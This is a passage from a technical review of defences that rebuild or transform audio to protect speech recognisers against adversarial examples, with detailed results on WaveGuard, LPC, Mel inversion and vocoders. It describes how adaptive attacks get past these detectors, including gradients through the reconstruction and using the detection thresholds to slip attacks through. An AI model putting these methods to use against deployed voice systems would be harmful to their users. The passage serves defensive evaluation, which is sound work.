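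Strong quantisation or downsampling also degrades clean speech, so clean clips get high scores too. With 4 bits, the levels are 4,096 steps apart, so speech with a peak near 15,000 uses only about nine of them. A sampling rate of 2,000 Hz removes everything above 1,000 Hz, including the second formant of many vowels.

Yang and colleagues report figures that show both effects, though they measured errors against the true transcript because they were trying to recover the words. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech for 50 LibriSpeech clips and rounded the audio samples to multiples of a fixed step.

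| Rounding step | WER, clean clips | WER, attacked clips |
|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 3.1% | 102.8% |
| 128 | 3.2% | 49.7% |
| 256 | 3.5% | 29.1% |
| 512 | 12.0% | 25.1% |
| 1,024 | 30.7% | 36.6% |

Going from 128 to 256 removes a lot of the attack's effect with almost no harm to clean speech. Going from 512 to 1,024 makes both columns worse, because by then rounding causes most of the errors.

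A quantisation step of 1,024 corresponds to WaveGuard's 6 bits, if its levels cover the full range. A defender trying to recover the words should therefore avoid the setting that worked best for detection. Detection still works at this setting because a clean clip's transcript, even with a third of its words wrong, resembles the transcript from before quantisation much more than "browse to evil dot com" resembles the transcript that replaces it.

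The same pattern appears in neural audio codecs, trained networks that compress sound into a sequence of codes. They quantise the sound in stages, each encoding what the previous stage left over, so more stages preserve more detail. *Trade-offs Between Capacity and Robustness in Neural Audio Codecs* finds that few stages suppress the perturbation but damage the speech, while many stages preserve both. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) reports an apparent U-shaped curve of word errors under non-adaptive PGD, but also that a setting chosen from this curve may not hold up against an attacker who accounts for the codec.

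That warning applies to WaveGuard's sweep, which used a single non-adaptive attack. Other settings might have suited the universal perturbation better or changed the order of the five methods in the one column where their results differ.

### Getting the words back

WaveGuard's sample transcripts show that a defence can detect an attack without recovering the original words. In the first column below, the clean transcript was "i'm sure i don't know what you're talking about", and Carlini and Wagner's attack changed it to "browse to evil dot com". In the second, DeepSpeech transcribed the clean clip as "why didn't o call you back", and the universal perturbation changed this to "there ae little ied ne callyuack".

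| After | Targeted attack | Universal perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | i'm sure i didn't know whenc set's talking about | wa didn't i call you back |
| Quantisation | i'm sure i don't know what you' talking about | why didn't i call you back |
| Shelf filtering | srown to withe cot gom | lodidn't i call you back |
| Mel inversion | i'm sure i don't know what you'e talking about | why didn't i call you back |
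| LPC | absure i don't know what you' talking about | litwoted no col yo back |

Mel inversion and quantisation do best, and on the second clip they correct a mistake the recogniser made on the clean recording. LPC handles the targeted attack tolerably but fails on the universal one. After filtering, DeepSpeech outputs a damaged version of the attacker's phrase. That transcript is 10 edits away from the 22-character phrase "browse to evil dot com", a CER of 0.45, which is above the filter's threshold of 0.32. The detector therefore flags the audio, but the transcript does not show what the speaker said.

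Recovery was best against the imperceptible attack, as in the "hey google" example, and much worse against the robust attack. In the robust attack example, the speaker had said "he did find it soon after dawn and not far from the sand pits". LPC gave "and when i had never he ankle a handful for my little appointment", and Mel inversion gave "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment". Resampling recovered "and not far" among other words that nobody had spoken. The last word of the attacker's phrase, "appointment", remained after every transformation except resampling.

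On average, as in the samples, transcripts of robustly attacked clips stayed further from the clean transcripts after transformation than those of imperceptibly attacked clips did. This is probably because the robust perturbations are plainly audible, so a good deal of noise remains over the speech even after a transformation breaks up the target phrase.

Yang and colleagues had earlier concluded that input transformations offer only limited robustness. On 50 Common Voice clips, Carlini and Wagner's attack raised DeepSpeech's WER from 27.5% to 95.9%. The best transformation, rounding to multiples of 512, reduced it only to 68.5%. Downsampling to 8,000 Hz reduced it to 69.6%, and replacing each sample with the median of its neighbours reduced it to 73.6%.

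Hussain and colleagues present their recovery results as more favourable than the earlier study's for some attacks, but the two papers disagree less than this suggests. The clearest recoveries in WaveGuard come from the imperceptible attack on Lingvo, which the earlier study did not test. WaveGuard also compares the recovered transcript with the recogniser's output on the clean clip, so mistakes the recogniser makes on both usually aren't counted as errors, whereas the earlier study counts every departure from the true words. Both papers tested Carlini and Wagner's attack on Common Voice, but the near-perfect transcripts in the table come from a single clip, which is weak evidence against the earlier study's average over 50.

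The earlier result also depended heavily on the recordings. On LibriSpeech, where DeepSpeech already made few mistakes, the same rounding cut the WER under attack from 102.8% to 25.1%. The decoder's language model also lowered the WER. With a step of 256, Yang and colleagues measured 29.1% with the language model and 48.6% without it. Part of the apparent recovery therefore comes from the decoder producing a plausible sentence from a signal that is still damaged.

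Another defence, more like resynthesis, passed the audio features frame by frame through an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input into a short code and rebuild it. It performed worst of all. On LibriSpeech it raised the WER on clean speech from about 3% to 30% and left the WER on attacked clips at 99.4%. Rebuilding audio from a compact description evidently doesn't guarantee protection, since this code lost too much of the speech and apparently kept enough of the attack for it to still work.

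Single-word commands are easier to defend, but here too, stopping an attack doesn't always restore the correct label. Alzantot and colleagues' attack succeeded 84% of the time in this study, and rounding to multiples of 256 cut that to 2.1%. Only 63.8% of the attacked clips returned to their true label, so about a third were recognised as some other wrong command.

More recent results also vary with the attack. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* used WaveGuard to clean the input of OpenAI's Whisper-small recogniser against attacks computed on the undefended model. WaveGuard raised the WER on clean LibriSpeech audio from 4.8% to 6.8%. It lowered the WER from 61% to 15% under PGD, from 78% to 32% under MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to the gradient steps, and from 79% to 55% under VMI-FGSM, a further refinement. Researchers designed both refinements to make perturbations depend less on the model, which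 seems to help them survive processing too. A low-pass filter left WERs of 16%, 39% and 42% on the same three attacks, so it recovered more words than WaveGuard did under VMI-FGSM.

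## Attacks computed through the LPC and Mel reconstructions

WaveGuard compares two transcripts, and an attacker who knows this has to make them agree to avoid detection. Hussain and colleagues tested WaveGuard against an attacker who knows the recogniser's parameters, the exact transformation and the seed of LPC's random noise. They used DeepSpeech and the same 100 clips as in the non-adaptive experiments, and every attack had a target phrase.

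### Controlling two transcripts at once

Write τ for the attacker's phrase. The attack searches for a perturbation δ that makes this sum small:

ℓ(x + δ, τ) + ℓ(g(x + δ), τ), with ‖δ‖∞ < ε

The loss ℓ is the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss, which is also used to train recognisers such as DeepSpeech. It is the negative logarithm of the total probability of all the ways to spread the letters of τ over the frames, with repeats and blanks. So ℓ(x + δ, τ) is low when the recogniser transcribes the attacked audio as τ, and ℓ(g(x + δ), τ) is low when it still does so after the transformation g.

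The full objective allows a separate weight for each loss and a penalty on the energy of δ. Hussain and colleagues set both weights to 1, because the two losses were similar in size, and left out the penalty, so only the limit ε keeps the perturbation quiet. The search runs for 5,000 steps and cuts ε by a fifth whenever both transcripts match τ exactly.

The attacker doesn't need an exact match. The detector's threshold for LPC on DeepSpeech is 0.38, so if the target is "browse to evil dot com" (22 characters), the transcript after LPC can have eight wrong letters and still pass, since 8/22 is 0.36. The search doesn't count such a transcript as a success and doesn't go on to test a quieter version, so its loudness figures are probably somewhat higher than an attacker would need to avoid the alarm.

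### Why the identity gradient failed for LPC

To reduce ℓ(g(x + δ), τ), the attacker needs a gradient through g. Hussain and colleagues first used BPDA with the identity function as the stand-in for g, which was enough for quantisation and filtering. Rounding to 6 bits moves a sample by at most 512 steps, so if raising sample 300 of the rounded audio would reduce the loss, raising sample 300 of the input usually would too. Shelf filtering barely changes the middle frequencies and weakens the others. For resampling, the identity gradient worked only with loud perturbations, so the team wrote a differentiable version of the resampling step.

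With LPC, sample 300 of the output is filtered noise. Raising sample 300 of the input slightly changes the autocorrelation of the whole window and so changes the 20 coefficients, which raises some output samples and lowers others. Sample 300 of the output may well fall. The identity gradient therefore gives almost no information about how to change the input.

With limits of 2,000 and 16,000, the transcript after LPC had a CER of 0.85 against the target phrase, about as far from it as an unrelated sentence. The audio that had not been through LPC also missed the phrase, with a CER of 0.31 at the lower limit and 0.34 at the higher one. Without a defence, the same recogniser outputs the phrase exactly at a mean peak of 81. The search adds the two gradients and keeps only the sign of the sum for each sample, so a meaningless gradient for the rebuilt audio also makes the update worse for the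 attacked audio.

The detector caught every one of these attacks, but this doesn't show that LPC is a good defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) treats such a result as a sign of a faulty attack. An attacker who may distort the audio without limit should always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the original. A limit of 16,000 is already above the peak of typical speech in these clips.

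Hussain and colleagues then wrote differentiable versions of both reconstructions. The LPC version solves the least-squares problem for each window and filters the same noise as the defence. The Mel version differentiates through the inversion, including the Griffin-Lim iterations. Both attacks run the real defence forwards and use the differentiable version only to compute the gradient. The Mel version may not match the defence perfectly, because the paper names both LWS and Griffin-Lim as ways for the defence to estimate phases, and the attack differentiates only through Griffin-Lim. Attackers of neural codecs similarly have to choose a differentiable substitute, because a codec's quantiser has no useful gradient either.

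### How loud the attack has to be

In the table, the level compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the speech, and the next column gives it as a percentage. "Before g" and "after g" give the share of clips from which DeepSpeech output the exact target phrase.

| Transformation | Limit ε | Mean peak | Level | Share of speech peak | Before g | After g | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
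| None | 500 | 81 | −45.3 dB | 0.5% | 100% | – | – |
| Shelf filtering | 500 | 92 | −44.1 dB | 0.6% | 91% | 72% | 0.45 |
| Quantisation | 500 | 215 | −36.7 dB | 1.5% | 100% | 81% | 0.11 |
| Resampling | 500 | 342 | −32.7 dB | 2.3% | 100% | 78% | 0.31 |
| LPC | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 3.4% | 43% | 0% | 0.94 |
| Mel inversion | 500 | 500 | −29.4 dB | 3.4% | 34% | 0% | 0.97 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 6.7% | 72% | 0% | 0.77 |
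| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 1,000 | −23.5 dB | 6.7% | 53% | 0% | 0.92 |
| LPC | 4,000 | 2,167 | −16.7 dB | 15% | 100% | 73% | 0.21 |
| Mel inversion | 4,000 | 2,461 | −15.1 dB | 18% | 100% | 31% | 0.48 |

Hussain and colleagues count a defence as completely broken when the AUC falls to 0.5 or below. By that measure, the three simple transformations break at a limit of 500, while LPC and Mel inversion break only at 4,000. The paper gives the Mel peak as 2,479 in its text and 2,461 in its table. Compared with an attack on undefended DeepSpeech, the perturbation has to be about 1 dB louder for filtering, 9 dB for quantisation, 13 dB for resampling, 29 dB for LPC and 30 dB for Mel inversion. Carlini and Wagner had needed a perturbation roughly 15 dB louder for their attack to survive MP3 compression.

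The AUC for quantisation is far below 0.5 because the attack makes the two transcripts agree more closely than they do for ordinary speech, which 6-bit rounding damages. A defender could in principle flag pairs that agree too closely, but that would also flag the clearest legitimate recordings.

These results support only the claim that, against this attack on this recogniser, rebuilding the speech forces the attacker to add much more audible noise than rounding, resampling or filtering does. It doesn't make the system immune. The extra noise matters if a person is listening and can intervene, but much less if the recording goes straight to an automatic transcription service or the voice assistant is in an empty room.

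### Attacks that pass before the defence "breaks"

The paper's accuracy figures are less reassuring than the AUC of 0.94. Hussain and colleagues kept the detection thresholds from the non-adaptive tests, at which LPC and Mel inversion had classified every clean clip correctly. If the clean clips scored the same in the adaptive test, every error in that test was an undetected attack.

| Transformation | Limit ε | Accuracy | Attacks that pass, out of 100 |
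|---|---|---|---|
| Mel inversion | 500 | 95.5% | 9 |
| LPC | 500 | 86.0% | 28 |
| Mel inversion | 1,000 | 84.0% | 32 |
| LPC | 1,000 | 72.5% | 55 |

The last column is calculated from the accuracies, using 100 clean and 100 attacked clips. At a limit of 1,000, more than half of the attacks escaped detection by LPC, although no clip was transcribed as the exact target phrase after LPC. Those transcripts had a mean CER of 0.29 from the target, and the detection threshold of 0.38 allows a difference that large. Before LPC, 72 of the 100 clips were transcribed as the exact phrase, so at least 27 clips both produced it and escaped detection. The attacks at this limit were at −23.5 dB, about 7 dB quieter than the level at which the paper counts LPC as broken.

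A defender could lower the threshold, but this would cause more false alarms. Hussain and colleagues report that Mel inversion caught more adaptive attacks than the other defences when false alarms had to be extremely rare, so they recommend it for user-facing systems. On these figures, it is better than LPC at every false-alarm limit they tried.

The mean peaks at the 4,000 limit also need careful interpretation, because Hussain and colleagues report no results for limits between 1,000 and 4,000, and each mean combines clips on which the attack succeeded easily with clips on which it never succeeded. An attacker who can choose the recording would pick one that is easy to attack.

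The Mel figures are also slightly inconsistent. At the limits of 500 and 1,000, where the attack never produced the phrase after Mel inversion, the mean peak equals the limit. If the 69% of clips that failed at 4,000 had also stayed at the limit, they alone would contribute 2,760 to the mean, more than the published mean of 2,461. Some of those perturbations must therefore have been smaller. They may have worked during the search but failed in the final scoring, which can happen when a transcript depends on a delicate pattern.

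### What a listener would notice

At the breaking points, the perturbation's peak is about a sixth of the speech's, but this ratio understates the noise. Speech reaches its peak only briefly and is much quieter most of the time, while an attack that moves every sample by the sign of a gradient tends to stay near its limit throughout.

Figures in Hossen and Hei's *aaeCAPTCHA* (2022) allow a rough correction. In a PGD attack on 500 LibriSpeech clips with a perturbation limit of 350, the speech had 15.9 dB more energy than the perturbation. Scaling that perturbation up to a peak of 2,167 or 2,461 would add about 16 or 17 dB, giving it roughly as much energy as the speech. This estimate could be several decibels out, because it assumes that WaveGuard's clips are about as loud and that its attack uses a similar share of the allowed amplitude. Even so, a listener would hear loud, continuous noise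 over a voice they could probably still follow. By the same scaling, at a peak of 1,000 the speech would have about five times the energy of the noise.

Hussain and colleagues call a peak of 500 fairly perceptible, though it doesn't mask the speech. Their description of the perturbations that defeat the simple transformations as small and inaudible is harder to accept. The perturbation that beats resampling has a level of −32.7 dB, close to the mean of −31 dB in Carlini and Wagner's original attack, and Qin and colleagues' listeners often heard noise in that attack's examples. Resynthesis probably forces the attacker to use loud noise instead of faint noise, and only filtering lets them stay close to the level that works without a defence.

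The adaptive attack limits only the peak of the perturbation and doesn't use auditory masking, which would place the noise where loud speech hides it. An attack that combined gradients through the reconstruction with masking like Qin and colleagues' might be much less noticeable than one would expect at −15 dB, but WaveGuard's experiments don't include one.

### Volume without knowledge of the defence

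In the transfer test, Hussain and colleagues scaled up perturbations computed against undefended DeepSpeech. The detector's AUC stayed at 0.99 for both reconstructions, and its accuracy stayed between 97% and 99%. The loudest perturbation had a peak of 8,000 and a level of −5.4 dB, which is more than half the peak of the speech and well above what the adaptive attack needed.

Knowing the defence therefore helps an attacker far more than volume does. The result also counts in favour of the adaptive test. Tramèr and colleagues regard it as a warning sign when an adaptive attack does no better than one that ignores the defence, and here the adaptive attack did much better.

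The transfer test covers only perturbations computed on a model with no defence. An attacker who guesses that a system uses resynthesis could compute the attack through Mel inversion and try it on a system that uses LPC, or compute it through both. If such attacks transferred badly, a defender could benefit from keeping the choice of transformation secret or changing it at random. WaveGuard's results don't settle how well such attacks transfer.

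### When the system transcribes only the rebuilt audio

All these figures describe a detector. A system that uses resynthesis to purify its input ignores the transcript of x + δ, which leaves the attacker with one loss to reduce:

ℓ(g(x + δ), τ), with ‖δ‖∞ < ε

Any perturbation that produces the exact target phrase from both the unprocessed and the reconstructed audio also defeats a purifier, which transcribes only the reconstruction. The quietest successful attack on a purifier therefore can't be louder than the quietest one that controls both transcripts, and it may be quieter because it has only one transcript to control. WaveGuard's table doesn't show how much quieter, because its attacks always targeted both transcripts and, at perturbation limits of 500 and 1,000, often failed to get the phrase from either.

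The detector's tolerance makes the comparison even harder. Of the 55 attacks that passed the LPC detector at a limit of 1,000, none gave the exact phrase after LPC. A purifier would have output a damaged version of each command, and some of these might have had no effect. Neither 1,000 nor 2,167 is therefore an estimate of the peak needed to defeat LPC as a purifier.

An attacker who only wants to spoil the transcript has an even easier task, and Hossen and Hei's results give some idea of how easy it is when the transformation is simple. Their system adds adversarial noise to audio CAPTCHAs, the spoken puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, so the program trying to get in is the one that cleans the audio. Rounding the samples to multiples of 1,024 raised the share of attacked clips that the Jasper speech recogniser transcribed perfectly from 4.4% to 16.4%. When Hossen and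 Hei used BPDA to account for the rounding, the share fell back to 6.0%, and the speech-to-noise ratio dropped by only 0.3 dB.

### What the results suggest about the mechanism

Against LPC, an attack that had failed at a limit of 16,000 broke the detector at a mean peak of 2,167 after a change to the gradient alone. Some of LPC's apparent strength therefore came from hindering the attacker's search, which a better gradient overcame. It is still unclear whether 2,167 reflects what the coefficients can carry or only the next point at which the search gets stuck.

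Mel inversion raised the loudness an attack required more than any other transformation did. This is more puzzling than the LPC result, because discarding what the Mel bands ignore should hinder an attack on DeepSpeech only slightly. It suggests that the increase came from errors in the inversion, poor gradients through Griffin-Lim, or both. If poor gradients stopped the attack, the Mel figure is the one most likely to fall when someone uses a better search method.

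The loudness an attack needs doesn't depend only on how badly the transformation damages the words. Rounding as coarse as WaveGuard's badly damaged clean speech in Yang and colleagues' tests, but the attack had to be only 9 dB louder to overcome quantisation. The loudness may depend more on how far the waveform moves, or on how easily the attacker can predict the movement. Running the attack at several LPC orders and Mel band counts would help to separate these explanations, but Hussain and colleagues used one setting for each transformation.

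### How thorough the adaptive test was

Tramèr and colleagues give good reason to be wary of a defence that has passed only its designers' own adaptive test. They got past all thirteen defences they examined from leading machine-learning conferences, almost all of which had come with such a test, and needed no new techniques to do it. In most cases, the original attack had used a poorly chosen loss function, stopped too soon or left out part of the defence.

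One of the thirteen was Yang and colleagues' detector, which compares the transcript of part of a clip with that of the whole, so the attacker has to control both, as with WaveGuard. Its designers had tried almost the right attack, but it didn't always succeed, even with no limit on the distortion. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that it failed because of the attack code or the use of a single weight for both losses. Their own version also weighted the losses equally, and it fooled the detector on every clip. The median peak distortion rose from 41 to 46, about 1 dB.

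The tiny increase shows how much a defence's reputation can depend on details of the attack, but it doesn't mean that resynthesis would be as weak as that detector. The detector is much easier to attack than LPC because it transcribes an unaltered piece of the waveform, so the gradient passes straight through.

By these standards WaveGuard's test is better than most. It includes the whole defence in the loss, uses the real transformation on the forward pass, gives the attacker the noise seed, and keeps raising the limit until the detector fails. Many later papers test their defences less thoroughly. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) criticises an image defence that a leading security conference accepted without an adaptive test, and whose designers reported higher accuracy under attack than without an attack.

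But the results suggest that the attack could be stronger. When it also had to work after Mel inversion, it got the phrase from the unprocessed audio on only 34% of clips at a limit of 500, although the undefended attack does this every time at a peak of 81. The two losses evidently conflicted. This is a reason to try other weights, although equal weights are a reasonable starting point, as the attack on Yang and colleagues' detector shows. At a limit of 4,000, the attack still missed the exact phrase after Mel inversion on 69% of clips, and Hussain and colleagues didn't report a run with a higher limit to see whether it would ever succeed on all of them.

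They also used a single optimiser, starting from zero and running for 5,000 steps with one step size. On one image defence, Tramèr and colleagues lowered the accuracy from 48% to 26% by tripling the step size alone, and to 10% by running 250 steps. Repeated starts and a different kind of attack lowered it to zero. Five thousand steps is a lot, but the search may still not have converged, especially through a reconstruction with such uneven gradients. Tramèr and colleagues also found that gradient-free attacks can do better when the loss is hard to differentiate, so such attacks seem worth trying on Griffin-Lim.

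The fixed noise seed, by contrast, makes LPC easier to attack. Fresh noise on every run might force an attacker to use a louder perturbation. Mehlman and colleagues add random noise to the Mel coefficients before resynthesis. Tramèr and colleagues warn that randomness rarely helps a defence unless there is a principled reason for it. LPC with fresh noise could still be an exception, and this would be easy to test.

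The experiment's scope also limits its conclusions. DeepSpeech is an old design, and Hussain and colleagues didn't repeat the adaptive attack on Lingvo. A newer recogniser could transcribe rebuilt speech more accurately, which would let the defender set a lower threshold, but it might also respond to subtler changes in the envelope. The experiment used only 100 clips with targeted phrases, so it doesn't cover attackers who only want to cause errors.

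### Later tests of the detector

Wu and Rajan (2021), in *Catch Me If You Can*, tested WaveGuard against attacks that aim only to cause errors and need no knowledge of the recogniser. The attacks alter only the parts of the sound that louder sounds nearby should mask. One version raises these parts as far as masking allows, and another deletes them. On Common Voice clips, 39% to 44% of DeepSpeech's words were wrong, and WaveGuard's AUC was 0.52 to 0.56, barely above chance.

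The likely reason is that no lossy transformation can restore quiet sounds that the recogniser relied on once the attack has deleted them, so the transcript has much the same mistakes before and after the transformation. Tramèr and colleagues consider untargeted attacks on speech uninteresting because they typically only cause misspellings. But with around four words in ten wrong, a dictated message would be close to useless.

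Wu and Rajan also report an AUC of only 0.67 for Carlini and Wagner's attack, against which WaveGuard had scored 0.99 or 1.00 with every transformation. The two results aren't comparable, because Wu and Rajan used the faulty transcripts from their own attacks as target phrases, and these still shared many words with the true sentence. An attack towards such a phrase changes the transcript only a little, so undoing the attack also changes it little.

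These scores show a weakness in comparing transcripts. The detector is good at detecting when the whole sentence has been replaced, but poor at detecting partial damage. This weakness would probably affect resynthesis too, but the scores don't show that LPC or Mel inversion in particular has been defeated, because Wu and Rajan illustrate the detector with resampling and don't name the transformation behind their scores.

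Other attack papers have tested the simpler transformations. *PhantomSound* (2023), an attack on commercial speech services, tested 1,190 adversarial clips against resampling, quantisation and low-pass filtering. Resampling at 4,000 Hz stopped about 60% of the attacks on IBM's and Amazon's services, but the paper concludes that such processing can't protect them. Hossen and Hei cite WaveGuard's finding that bypassing LPC or Mel inversion requires a perturbation with a peak above 2,000, but they test other transformations. By 2026 attackers had begun to compute perturbations through neural vocoders, as *Beyond Waveform Robustness* does, but these reconstruct audio differently from the pseudoinverse and Griffin-Lim. None of these papers repeats the adaptive attack on LPC or Mel inversion, so none independently checks the figures of 2,167 and 2,461.

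## Neural vocoders as the inverse of the Mel spectrogram

A neural vocoder replaces the pseudoinverse and Griffin-Lim with a network trained on recorded speech. The rebuilt speech sounds much more natural, which should help the recogniser. But the network is also fully differentiable, so an attacker who has its parameters can compute exact gradients without backpropagating through dozens of Griffin-Lim iterations.

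### How a vocoder fills in the missing detail

The pseudoinverse blurs the high harmonics together. A vocoder can infer the pitch from the narrow low bands and place the high harmonics correctly, because it learned from recordings in which low and high harmonics are multiples of the same pitch. It also produces the phases directly, instead of searching for phases that fit a set of magnitudes.

Parallel WaveGAN and MelGAN, the vocoders in the main defence studies, are generative adversarial networks (GANs). A generator turns the Mel spectrogram into a waveform, and a discriminator scores how much a waveform resembles a real recording. Training adjusts the discriminator to distinguish recordings from generated speech, and the generator to raise the score of its output. "Adversarial" here refers to the opposition between the two networks, not to adversarial attacks.

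Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Parallel WaveGAN*, start from random noise with one value for each output sample. Thirty layers of convolutions turn this noise into speech, using the Mel spectrogram, stretched to the same length, as a guide. Training minimises

L = L_STFT + 4 · L_adv

The adversarial loss L_adv is (1 − D(x̂))², averaged over the training clips, where D(x̂) is the discriminator's score for the generated speech x̂. It is zero when D(x̂) is 1, the score of a real recording. The other term, L_STFT, measures how much the STFT magnitudes of x̂ differ from those of the original speech, averaged over window lengths of 10, 25 and 50 milliseconds. Listeners rated the generated speech 1.36 out of 5 when the loss used only the 25-millisecond window and 4.06 when it used all three, compared with 4.46 for recordings.

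*MelGAN* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) generates speech from the Mel spectrogram alone. Its generator lengthens the spectrogram by factors of 8, 8, 2 and 2, so each frame becomes 256 samples. Three discriminators evaluate the output at the full, half and quarter sampling rates, and a further loss compares their internal responses to real and generated speech. Listeners rated MelGAN 3.61, Griffin-Lim 1.57 and real speech 4.52. Feeding random noise to the generator made little audible difference, so Kumar and colleagues left it out. MelGAN therefore always produces the same waveform from a given Mel spectrogram, unlike Parallel WaveGAN, whose output varies slightly with its noise input.

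Neither vocoder's training compares waveforms sample by sample, so the output can have different phases from the original. The difficulty with Mel features remains, though, because the vocoder receives the attacked Mel values unchanged. Joshi and colleagues hope that a vocoder trained on clean speech will bring attacked speech back towards the patterns it learned. This could happen if the attack produces Mel values that never occur in speech. But the training doesn't teach the network to correct a Mel spectrogram, because the STFT loss trains it to match the magnitudes of the speech the spectrogram came from.

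### Blocking a command without saving the sentence

Żelasko and colleagues trained a Parallel WaveGAN on 100,000 LibriSpeech utterances, placed it in front of DeepSpeech 2 and attacked 100 test utterances. All figures in the table are word error rates. The PGD attack has a perturbation limit of 0.01, about 330 on the 16-bit scale. The last two columns show Qin and colleagues' imperceptible attack, measured first against the speaker's words and then against the attacker's phrase.

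| DeepSpeech 2 | Clean | PGD, 0.01 | Imperceptible, true words | Imperceptible, attacker's phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 10.9% | 97.5% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| Vocoder | 14.1% | 38.4% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| Vocoder, noise-trained recogniser | 17.0% | 32.1% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, attacked through the vocoder | 17.5% | 76.7% | 97.6% | 93.0% |

The vocoder completely removed the attacker's phrase and recovered about half of the speaker's words when the attacker had no access to it. When the attack went through the vocoder, almost none of the speaker's words were recovered, but the attacker's phrase still did not appear. This last row is best compared with the row above it, because both use a recogniser that Żelasko and colleagues had trained on noisy speech.

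The defence thus kept the attacker from controlling the output but did not keep the recogniser working. A garbled transcript is a safe failure for a voice assistant that can unlock a door, where preventing control matters most, but it is harmful in live captions or the transcript of an emergency call. An attacker with gradients through the vocoder could make the system unusable at will, and the 93% error against the attacker's chosen phrase does not protect against this.

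The 93% also does not prove that control is impossible, because it is an average and could include a few clips on which the attacker got the whole phrase. The attack was also modest, running for 100 steps to find the phrase and 25 more to hide the noise, starting from a peak limit of about 330. WaveGuard's Mel inversion blocked every exact phrase at limits of 500 and 1,000 but not at 4,000, so a longer and louder attack might get a phrase through the vocoder too.

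In the same study, the vocoder worked better with the Transformer-based recogniser, raising clean WER only from 4.4% to 5.3%. With noise training as well, the recogniser's WER under the imperceptible attack was 15.8%, compared with 102.6% undefended. But Żelasko and colleagues did not compute attacks through the vocoder for the Transformer, because this required too much computation, so the study's best results were not tested against this harder attack. DeepSpeech 2 did worse partly because it had not been trained on vocoder output. Retraining it on resynthesised speech reduced its clean WER from 17.0% to 11.3%, almost back to the undefended level.

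### Adding noise to the Mel bands

Mehlman and colleagues compared the two vocoders on DeepSpeech 2, retraining the recogniser for each. They also tested a method they call Mel domain noise flooding, which adds random noise to the Mel spectrogram before the vocoder turns it back into sound. The table gives WER under untargeted PGD with 100 steps. An L2 limit restricts the square root of the summed squared changes, so on a ten-second clip a limit of 1.5 allows a root-mean-square change of about 120 on the 16-bit scale. The baseline adds random noise to the waveform and averages the recogniser's letter probabilities over five runs.

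| Defence | Clean | L2, 0.5 | L2, 1.5 | Peak, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 57.1% | 87.9% | 115.4% |
| Noise on the waveform | 15.7% | 30.0% | 70.6% | 93.3% |
| MelGAN | 14.8% | 63.0% | 84.2% | 104.0% |
| MelGAN with Mel noise | 16.0% | 31.0% | 52.4% | 65.6% |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 17.6% | 26.2% | 39.2% | 41.7% |
| Parallel WaveGAN with Mel noise | 19.2% | 26.6% | 40.5% | 41.0% |

The Parallel WaveGAN rows cover 100 clips and the others 500, but the undefended scores on the two sets are close. MelGAN alone gave almost no protection, and at the lowest limit it made the transcripts slightly worse. Converting speech to about 80 Mel bands and back evidently isn't enough to stop an attack. Adding noise to the Mel bands helped MelGAN greatly but made no real difference to Parallel WaveGAN.

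Mehlman and colleagues added noise to each frequency band in proportion to the average strength of a PGD attack in that band, which put most of the noise at low frequencies. At an L2 limit of 1.5, this shaped noise worked better than equal noise in every band, with a WER of 52.4% compared with 64.0%. At a peak limit of 0.01, equal noise worked better, with a WER of 25.8% compared with 65.6% for shaped noise. The best shape therefore depends on the attack, which the defender doesn't know beforehand, and an attacker who knows the shape could move the perturbation into the bands with less noise.

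The noise also made the attacker's search somewhat harder. When the attacker used EOT, averaging gradients over five runs, the WER of MelGAN with Mel noise rose from 52.4% to 63.3%, which removed about a third of the benefit of adding noise. Five runs give only a rough average, so averaging over more might strengthen the attack further. Running ordinary PGD for 250 or 500 steps changed little, which suggests that gradient quality limited the attack more than the number of steps.

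The results for targeted attacks are of limited value because the Carlini-Wagner attack mostly failed even without a defence, with 66.7% of the target phrase's words wrong. With the defence, this error rate rose to 105.6%. Adding plain noise to the waveform also kept the target phrase from being transcribed, with an error rate of 100.0%, and left fewer errors against the true words, 43.8% compared with 56.3% for MelGAN with Mel noise.

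### Does randomness explain the gap?

The two vocoders receive the same kind of Mel spectrogram, yet one left a WER of 84.2% and the other 39.2%. Mehlman and colleagues suggest that Parallel WaveGAN's random input kept changing the attacker's gradients, which fits the finding that extra noise gave it no further benefit. If they are right, the vocoder's advantage comes from obstructing the attacker's use of gradients.

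Using EOT against Parallel WaveGAN alone, or freezing its noise and repeating the attack, would directly test the role of randomness. Mehlman and colleagues report EOT only for MelGAN with Mel noise. The vocoders also differ in architecture, losses and training, and each had its own retrained recogniser, so randomness is only one of several possible causes.

Other studies give reasons to doubt that randomness is enough. Żelasko and colleagues' attack through Parallel WaveGAN raised the WER to 76.7% in seven steps, while Mehlman and colleagues' attack reached 41.7% in 100 steps at the same stated limit of 0.01. Żelasko and colleagues' attack aimed at random phrases, which if anything is harder than just causing errors. Mehlman and colleagues' 41.7% is closer to the 32% to 38% that Żelasko and colleagues measured when the attacker couldn't see the vocoder.

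One possible reason is that Mehlman and colleagues' attack did not have exact gradients through Parallel WaveGAN. The paper defines its white-box attacks as having full knowledge of the recogniser, but doesn't specify whether the gradient through each vocoder was exact or approximate. The attack clearly succeeded against MelGAN. If the software handled the two vocoders differently, the gap could come from the test rather than the defences. The two studies also used different copies of the vocoder and recogniser, so comparing them can't establish whether this is the reason, but it does make the 39.2% a doubtful measure of how well Parallel WaveGAN resists an informed attacker.

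### Approximate and exact gradients

Joshi and colleagues directly measured the effect of the gradient in speaker recognition. Their system had to identify which of 40 people was talking in 1,283 LibriSpeech recordings. They defended it by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 (on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1), then passing the audio through Parallel WaveGAN. Averaged over all attacks, accuracy was 93%, compared with 52% without a defence.

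That 93% comes from BPDA, which only approximates the vocoder's gradient. Joshi and colleagues also computed exact gradients through the vocoder. The table gives accuracy under the basic iterative method (BIM), which is PGD with a peak limit, and under a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that minimises the L2 norm.

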